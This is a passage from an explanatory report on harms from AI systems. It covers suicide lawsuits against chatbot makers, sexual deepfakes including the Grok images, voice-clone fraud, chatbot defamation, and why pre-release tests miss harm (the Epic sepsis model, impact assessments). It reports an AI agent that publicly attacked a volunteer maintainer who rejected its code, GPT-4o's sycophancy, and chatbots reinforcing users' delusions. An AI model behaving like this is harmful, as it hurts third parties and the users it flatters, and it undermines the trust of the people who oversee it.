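In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design (George Mason University, 2026). Treating it as a product matters because American law can hold the maker of a defective product liable even if the maker was not careless. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others over harm to teenagers. No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

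Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that the company's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. They also allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

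OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, the company said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he got around ChatGPT's safeguards and broke the terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

The referrals to help are relevant but do not rule out harm. OpenAI has said that in long conversations a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and later give an unsafe reply. Earlier suicidal thoughts would not rule out harm either, because a person who is already at risk can be made worse. The case was still pending in December 2026.

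### The coordinated cases and the states' lawsuits

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that Raine's case and 12 others against OpenAI go forward together, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 cases by 1 December. Coordination lets one judge handle shared legal questions and the exchange of evidence, but it does not mean that the judge considers the claims justified.

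Most of the claims are for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules for products don't apply. The families reply that choices such as making ChatGPT emotionally intimate are design defects. This dispute was unresolved on 1 December. If OpenAI wins it, the families could still claim negligence, but they would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

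One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. His father alleges that it acted as a philosophy mentor, steered his son towards dark ideas, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he disclosed suicidal thoughts. Another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's bad medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

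Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the coordinated litigation began with cases about GPT-4o. Many Reddit users grieved when the same model was retired. Withdrawing a model to protect some users can therefore hurt others, which is a reason to give notice and support, but not to keep a dangerous model running.

In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. On 13 April 2026, a judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the case should end because of a parallel state lawsuit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

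On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other consumers that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent.

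Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. OpenAI responded that it already offers parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. The allegations have not yet been tested in court. The states' suits may be easier to win than the families' cases, because a state can often prove deceptive marketing without proving that the product caused a particular death.

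### What would establish causation

Suicides among chatbot users do not by themselves show that chatbots are dangerous. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Among 100 million chatbot users with the same average risk, about 14,000 would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 1 per cent, there would be about 140 more suicides, far too few to notice in the total.

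A trial could ethically compare existing safeguards with new ones that might be better. But to have a good chance of detecting a 10 per cent difference in deaths, it would need to follow about 20 million people for a year. Emergency visits and suicide attempts are more common, so a trial that measured them could be much smaller. If a provider introduced a safeguard in some regions first, researchers could also compare changes in emergency visits there with changes elsewhere. Either method would be more informative if users agreed to let researchers link their chat records to their medical records.

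Proof that chatbots increase the risk of suicide in general would not show that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. To show that, investigators would need the complete conversations, not extracts chosen by either side, and evidence of the person's state of mind before the conversations began. They would also need to consider what else was happening in the person's life, since suicide rarely has a single cause. Finally, they would need to judge whether the person would probably have survived if the chatbot had responded more safely.

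Under California law, plaintiffs generally have to show that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the only cause. A jury could therefore find OpenAI liable even if it accepted that Raine was already at serious risk. It could also decide that the same outcome was likely whatever ChatGPT had written.

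## How does AI harm people who never used it?

AI systems also harm people who have never used them, and who therefore can't avoid the harm by quitting. A student can use an app to make a fake nude of a classmate, a fraudster can imitate a daughter's voice on the phone, and a chatbot can tell a stranger that an innocent man is a criminal.

These people are hard to protect because most safeguards act on the user. Age checks, parental controls, warnings and account bans do little for the person in a photograph, who accepted no terms, has no settings to change and may not know the system exists. Jiao and colleagues point out that controls on who may use an app cannot help a girl whose classmate already has it, so protection has to come from limits on what the app will produce. Providers may also hear little about the harm because, as Rowe and colleagues note, complaint logs can miss harm to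 people who aren't users.

### Fake nudes at two schools

In 2023, pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo made fake nudes of more than 20 girls at their school, some as young as 11. A juvenile court later gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation. In the autumn of 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys had made similar images of them. One girl's mother said the school suspended a single boy for a day or two.

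The pupils who made the images were responsible for them, but they were punished only after the images had spread. App makers could have prevented the harm by not selling a product designed to make fake nudes, and app stores and payment companies could have refused to do business with them. Victims have little power over these businesses. When a New Jersey girl sued one app maker in October 2025, her lawyers struggled even to deliver the court papers, because the company was registered in the British Virgin Islands and apparently run from Belarus.

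Surveys suggest that sexual deepfakes are common. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said someone had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them. The child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and about 6 per cent of the teenagers said they had been victims. UNICEF estimated in 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims within a year.

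The best evidence on how victims are affected comes from research on intimate images in general. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 people that found isolation, broken relationships and a lasting sense of threat, as well as immediate distress. Those interviews predate the current tools, and fake images may affect victims differently. But a victim can rarely prove to everyone who saw a realistic image that it is fake.

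### The Grok images of early 2026

Grok, a chatbot from xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI also owns. In December 2025, Grok gained the ability to edit images. Users could publicly ask it to alter someone's photograph, and it would post the result in the same thread. A single request could therefore both create a sexual fake and distribute it, which had usually been separate steps.

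Requests for Grok images surged after Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted one of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The New York Times team used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000. Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, after X had introduced restrictions.

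| Estimate by | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41% of images) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million (65% of images) |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person without consent | About 1,500 of 50,000 conversations with images (3%) |

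The two January estimates include pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and neither measured consent. Some people may have requested the pictures of themselves, so the number of non-consensual images on X was probably lower than 3 million. But nobody outside the company could count the images users made privately in Grok's app.

The campaign group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds uncertainty. Even so, the scale was new. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, now closed, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

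Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition, so the fall from 65 to 3 per cent doesn't show how well the restrictions worked. They also couldn't retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for breaking its rules. Their results are more useful for showing who was targeted. About 81 per cent of the people depicted looked female, and 23 per cent were private individuals rather than public figures.

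### What xAI changed and how regulators responded

X limited Grok's image-making to paying users on 8 January. About a week later, it said it would block requests to Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that the block applied only where such images were illegal. According to Conger and colleagues, the restrictions did not at first cover Grok's own app or website.

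Removal was also slow, with 29 of the 101 images of children in the sample still online on 15 January (Gilmour, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, 2026). The restrictions on new images were incomplete. In Reuters tests cited in *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026), Grok still made sexualised pictures when users said that the subject had not consented.

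Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had not issued even provisional findings by then, though it can eventually fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the law does not cover images made in a private exchange with a chatbot.

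The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as low risk. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

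### American and European law on sexual fakes

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports having a deadline. Researchers reported sexual fakes to X as non-consensual, and X removed none in three weeks. When the researchers complained of copyright infringement instead, X acted quickly.

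The act covers publishing an image or threatening to, but not making one. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it would exclude many of the Grok bikini pictures. A victim also has to find an image before asking for its removal. Fontana and colleagues cite a study that found new American regulation had not reduced activity on three forums where people make sexual fakes.

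The European Union has gone further by regulating the systems themselves. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned providers from selling AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse images. The ban also covers general-purpose systems that lack effective safeguards if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A separate directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such fakes when it is likely to cause serious harm.

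NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites for making fake nudes were still available in the EU on the day the ban began. The ten sites had drawn more than 6 million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' continued availability shows why regulators also need help from the companies that lead people to such sites. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools.

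The EU has also required labels on deepfakes since August. Labels can help people who might be deceived, but they do little for the person shown in a sexual deepfake, who can be humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Impersonation for fraud

Criminals use AI to imitate people's voices or faces and trick others into handing over money. This harms the person who pays and, in a different way, the person they imitate. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, from Florida, handed over $15,000 after a caller who sounded like her crying daughter claimed to have caused a car accident. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues.

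People are poor at spotting AI voice clones. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners thought a real voice and its AI clone were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. A frightened parent on a bad phone line would probably do no better.

Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which did not separate the losses due to AI. The FBI's *2025 Internet Crime Report* (2026) separately counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were about 22,000 of them, and they accounted for about $893 million (4 per cent) of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses.

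The FBI figure could be too low, since a successful imitation leaves the victim with no reason to mention AI. It could also overstate the harm AI caused. Some victims may wrongly assume that a caller used AI, and criminals were already tricking grandparents with stories about arrested grandchildren long before they could copy voices. To isolate AI's contribution, investigators would need to know which victims would have refused to pay a less convincing caller. Call recordings would help, but most victims don't have them.

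Makers of voice software can interrupt this kind of fraud by checking that a speaker has agreed to be copied, but four of the six products Consumer Reports assessed in 2025 had no meaningful check. Banks can interrupt it by delaying unusual payments. British banks have had a strong reason to do so since October 2024, when they became responsible for refunding most victims of domestic transfer fraud, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost.

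### False statements about real people

A chatbot can damage someone's reputation even when no user intends harm. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI for defamation, and other people have brought defamation suits against other providers.

| Claimant and provider | False statement | Outcome |
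|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, OpenAI | That he was accused of embezzlement | A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Jeffery Battle, Microsoft | Mixed him up with a convicted terrorist who has a similar name | A judge sent the case to private arbitration in 2024 |
| Robby Starbuck, Meta | That he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | The parties settled in August 2025 |
| Campact, xAI | That the German campaign group received taxpayers' money | A Hamburg court provisionally barred xAI from repeating the claim in 2025 |

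The Walters ruling depended heavily on its facts. The journalist knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, soon confirmed that the claim was false and never published it. The judge found that a reasonable reader in that position would not have believed the claim, and that Walters had neither proved fault nor suffered damage. That reasoning would be much weaker if many readers believed a false claim. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-written search summary that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

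A model isn't a legal person, so a claimant in these cases has to hold a company or a user responsible for its words. American law generally protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided. This protection applies more clearly to a search engine that quotes a newspaper than to a chatbot that composes a new sentence. OpenAI did not rely on it against Walters. The Hamburg court treated Grok's statement as xAI's own.

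It is more reasonable to treat the provider as the speaker of a false accusation when the model invents it in answer to an ordinary question. The user could have checked the answer, but only the provider could have made the model less likely to invent the accusation. A user who deliberately coaxes a false accusation out of a chatbot and posts it deserves much more of the blame. A warning that chatbots make mistakes protects the accused person only if readers take it seriously.

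### An agent that attacked a volunteer

AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as writing code and publishing posts, can harm third parties without a person requesting each action. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the project, rejected the change because the project wanted contributions from people. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

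The agent's anonymous operator later said they had not ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared, though they had told the agent to hold strong opinions and not back down. Nobody can fully verify this account, so a person may have played a larger role in the post. Shambaugh could defend himself in public, and the agent posted an apology. Someone less familiar with the technology might not have known what was attacking them or how to respond.

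The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that included fake quotations from Shambaugh, which an AI tool had generated. The site retracted the article.

The operator could have prevented the attack most easily, by reading posts before the agent published them. The maker of the agent software could have required approval for posts about named people, and the model's provider could have trained the model to refuse to write personal attacks. The website that hosted the post could only remove it after it was published.

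### Whether misuse is the user's responsibility alone

X first responded to the Grok images by warning that anyone who prompted illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). There is a serious case for holding users responsible, because they choose the victim and intend the result. Few people would blame a camera maker for a voyeur's photographs. Strict filters also block legitimate requests, such as those for medical illustrations or satire.

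But the number of images Grok posted rose fourteenfold within days and fell sharply after X limited the feature to paying users. Some of the additional images were harmless, and Musk's posts drew attention to the feature. Still, users' characters can't have changed that fast, so the company's decisions must have greatly affected how many people were harmed. The comparison with a camera is also weak, since a camera doesn't create a fake nude and publish it from its maker's account.

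Holding a company responsible does not excuse the user, so a court can punish the pupil who made a fake nude and also fine the company that sold the app. The EU's test requires providers to have effective safeguards against foreseeable misuse, not to prevent every misuse, which would be unfair to expect. Fake nudes were plainly foreseeable by December 2025, two years after the cases in Almendralejo and Westfield.

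A company may not answer for a harm even when it is known to be responsible. Richards and colleagues found that many incidents involving major technology companies drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, produced the greatest demand for new laws.

Providers have the least control over models that anyone can download and alter, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. The provider can decide what to train the model on and whether to release it. After release, only the user can prevent the model from making a harmful image, and platforms can only limit how far the image spreads.

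## Why do tests before release miss these harms?

Providers decide whether to release a model largely by testing the model by itself. Those tests can catch many faults, but most of the harms described so far also depended on something outside the model, such as the Dutch rule requiring full repayment or the principal who overlooked a cancelled alert.

### What a standard evaluation measures

In a standard evaluation, testers give a model a fixed set of inputs, score its outputs against known answers or human ratings, and report an average. Using the same inputs for every model makes the test easy to repeat and comparisons fair, but it also means the test leaves out most of what happens when people use the system.

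Testing weapons-detection software on photographs could show how often it mistakes a bag for a gun, but not which school employees will receive the alert or whom they will call. A test of single replies can't show how a chatbot affects someone who talks to it every night for a year. A test of whether users get the image they asked for would count a convincing fake nude as a success, because it doesn't measure harm to the person depicted. In reported incidents involving children, failures in how organisations deployed a system seem to outnumber technical failures.

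*Reality Check* (2025) argues that the biggest weakness of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, may be that they don't account for how people interpret and act on output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that it meets people's needs. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda, phrases the validation question as "did I build the right system?" The health score that predicted spending would have passed verification because it predicted spending well. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that developers rarely check whether a good benchmark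 score leads to good results in use.

### The five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) traces these omissions to a habit that computer scientists learn in their first course. They learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore what surrounds it. This makes software reusable, but fairness depends on the whole process of hiring someone or setting bail, not just on the software. The paper describes five mistakes, or "traps", that result from this habit.

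| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Testing a model without the people who act on its output | A risk score passes a fairness test, but judges follow it for some defendants and ignore it for others |
| Portability | Moving a system to a setting it does not suit | French generators failed in West African villages because engineers had not considered how villagers would share them |
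| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of a disputed idea | A developer calls a score fair because it satisfies one of several conflicting definitions |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes the people around it | Hospital radiologists and technicians fought over who would control new CT scanners |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technology | A court buys a score to predict missed hearings without first trying reminders |

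Selbst and colleagues suggest that engineers include at least one social element in their model of the system, such as the judge who reads the score, but don't expect them to model a whole society. Their argument draws on case studies, so it doesn't measure how often each trap leads to harm, but it gives testers specific things to look for.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at more than half of the country's hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

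Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent), although it raised alerts for 6,971 patients. Only 843 of the flagged patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. Of those 843, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one they might have treated sooner.

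Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to local patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Both points are reasonable, but they also show that a hospital could learn little from the advertised figure about how the model would perform on its own patients.

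Doctors often begin treating sepsis before a patient meets the formal definition, and the model uses their orders as evidence. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, the model's score may rise soon afterwards. A test can count this as a correct prediction, even though the doctor has learned nothing new. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

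| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to the patient's discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before clinicians also showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 |

Some decline is expected because records contain less information early in a stay. But a score that does no better than chance until doctors act is useless as an early warning.

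In its analysis of its sepsis prediction tool, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss cases. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI).

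No definition of sepsis is plainly correct. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's newer model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The model's AUC was 0.89 under one standard definition, which identified 5,832 cases, and 0.94 under another, which identified 2,366.

**Portability.** The original model's accuracy varied across nine hospitals, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Conditions can also change within one hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the share of patients flagged each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent as COVID-19 arrived. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

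**Ripple effect.** Michigan paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. An alert can also distort later tests of the system. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders count towards a common definition of sepsis, so a false alarm may look correct.

**Solutionism.** A model's predictive accuracy doesn't establish whether using it helps patients. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of sepsis alerts in a Cleveland emergency department. Patients whose alerts went to doctors and a pharmacist got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care. This is better evidence of benefit than any AUC, but the trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist's attention. A hospital might get much of the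 gain by assigning a pharmacist to sepsis without buying a model.

None of these studies counted patients whom the model harmed. They are evidence of missed warnings and wasted attention, which could injure patients if staff came to rely on the alerts or began to ignore them.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. It uses an international definition of sepsis, which Epic told Becker's Hospital Review did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

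*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 stays and emergency visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the updated model beat the original at every site. In the Massachusetts test, excluding predictions made after doctors had ordered antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the AUC under the new definition, so Epic seems to have fixed much of the framing problem.

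Most alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. At a cutoff that caught 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within 12 hours. The cutoff needed to catch 60 per cent of cases also differs between sites. Michigan had to flag scores of 14 or higher, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to flag scores of 37 or higher. If Michigan used Emory's cutoff, it would miss many more cases.

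In August 2025, four years after the critical study, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

Before deciding whether to use the new version, the Massachusetts hospitals ran it for more than five months without showing clinicians the scores. This kind of silent test uses real patients and local records without exposing anyone to bad advice. But it can't show how the alerts would change what clinicians do, because nobody sees them.

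### Who decides what to test

*Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes how product teams divide their decisions. A product manager chooses which problem to solve, designers choose the default settings, and data scientists choose what a model predicts and the cutoff for acting on it. People who know the setting where a system will be used mostly give advice. Yoo and colleagues cite a review of 24 digital mental health tools. Clinicians took part in 17 of the projects, but none of the projects gave the tools' users the power to make decisions.

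Developers may also want different things from a system than its users do. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues asked 202 workers and 197 developers what AI should be like for particular tasks. Developers cared more about simplicity and speed, while workers cared more about precision and explanations. The researchers attribute 83 per cent of workplace incidents to AI that did not match workers' preferences. That figure deserves little weight, because the researchers used a language model to judge from news reports whether each incident would still have happened with a different system.

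Interview studies suggest that many developers lack the means or the motivation to look for harm. Deng and Balayn (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found limited training, uneven support from employers and few methods that fit daily work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes research that began as an attempt to improve one technology organisation's tools for responsible AI. The researchers found a bigger problem, which was that staff felt the process had little to do with them and resisted it. The researchers sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions in 2023 and formally interviewed five people, all at that one organisation, so others may differ.

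Pressure to release quickly is harder to document because it is mostly private. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last seven members of its ethics and society team. In a recording of an earlier meeting obtained by Platformer, an executive told the team that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its responsible AI policy. Yoo and colleagues note that several companies closed or sharply cut such teams in 2022 and 2023. These cuts removed people whose job was to look for harm, but no good estimate exists of how much harm followed.

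Even a well-staffed provider can't test everything, because it doesn't know each deployer's patients, staff and rules. Epic developed its first sepsis model on data from three health care organisations, and each hospital then had to choose a cutoff score for alerts. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 61 per cent of hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44 per cent had checked for bias. If a hospital finds a fault, its request for a fix competes with those of the provider's other customers.

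### Could anyone have known?

Providers can reply that many harms are unforeseeable and look obvious only in hindsight. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff found evidence of hindsight bias. People who had been told how a historical event turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who had not, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced their judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also acknowledges that tests before release can't reveal every failure.

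A fairer standard is whether somebody described the problem before the harm occurred.

| Case | Earlier warning | How specific |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, January 2020 | The police document reporting the face match said it was not grounds for arrest | Very |
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | In August 2025 consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate Grok's video tool for making sexual fakes of real people | Fairly |
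| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off | Vague |
| The surge in sepsis alerts, spring 2020 | Researchers knew that models can fail when the mix of patients changes, but no warning about this surge is on record | General only |

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company trusted the favourable results over its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

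The table can't show what share of harms are foreseeable, because people search for old warnings after a scandal and forget the warnings that came to nothing. A provider that acted on every complaint would release very little, so a more useful question is how much work a check would have taken. A few testers could have spent an afternoon trying Grok's new image feature on photographs of real people. Before arresting Williams, detectives could have asked him where he was on the day of the theft.

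Some side effects are also common enough to expect. Selbst and colleagues point to a long record of managers using new technology to tighten control over staff, and of people changing their behaviour when someone starts to measure it.

The surge in sepsis alerts is the strongest support for the providers' reply, since no test in 2018 would have included COVID-19. But a hospital could have limited the disruption by counting its alerts. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients flagged had risen from 9 to 15 per cent in the third week after the first COVID-19 case, shortly before Michigan paused its alerts.

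## Can an impact assessment predict harm?

An impact assessment is a structured attempt to work out whom a system may harm, how, and how badly, usually before an organisation starts using it. It covers the staff and rules around the system, which a test of the model alone does not. An assessment can show an organisation where to look for harm, but the best-documented case, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, suggests that assessments are much worse at predicting which harm will occur.

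### A triage assistant, step by step

Suppose a hospital's emergency department wants software that reads what patients type into a tablet on arrival and suggests how urgently each one needs care. A nurse can change the suggestion. The department handles 40,000 visits a year.

The assessors start by describing how staff will use the software, including at 3 a.m., when the only nurse on duty may follow its suggestions without checking them. They then list the people affected. These include patients and nurses, but also people who arrive by ambulance, who never touch the tablet but share the queue. The software may also work worse for some groups, such as people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes sudden, severe pain and sometimes life-threatening complications. They make 200 of the 40,000 visits.

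For each group, the assessors imagine how the software could be wrong, late, unavailable or misunderstood, and what would happen next. For instance, software trained on old records in which staff had underrated the pain of sickle cell patients might wrongly classify such patients as able to wait.

The assessors then rate each harm from 1 to 5 for severity and likelihood, and often multiply the two ratings. Suppose the hospital acts on any harm that scores 8 or more.

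| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with minor injuries wait 20 minutes longer | 2 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Nurses lose time correcting odd suggestions | 2 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| A sickle cell patient waits for hours during a life-threatening crisis | 5 | 1 | 5 | No |

The most serious harm gets no attention, partly because the assessors measured its likelihood across all patients, which made it look negligible. Suppose it happens in 1 of every 100 visits by people with sickle cell disease. That is two visits a year, or 1 in 20,000 of all visits. But a person with the disease who comes five times a year has nearly a 5 per cent chance each year of being left waiting at least once.

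Multiplying the ratings is also hard to justify, because they only rank harms. A death is not two and a half times as bad as a longer wait for a bandage, even if its rating is two and a half times as high. Even the ranking can be uncertain, because editors of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently, according to a finding cited by Vei and colleagues.

The hospital could instead rate likelihood separately for each group and require a decision on every harm of the highest severity, however rare. It would still have to weigh likelihood at some point, because almost any software could conceivably kill someone.

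Next, the assessors choose controls. A human check, such as "a nurse will check", is the easiest control to write down, but it often fails. Sending anyone whose record mentions sickle cell disease straight to a nurse would be safer, although this would miss patients whose records are held elsewhere. Someone with the authority to refuse then decides whether to go ahead, and records why.

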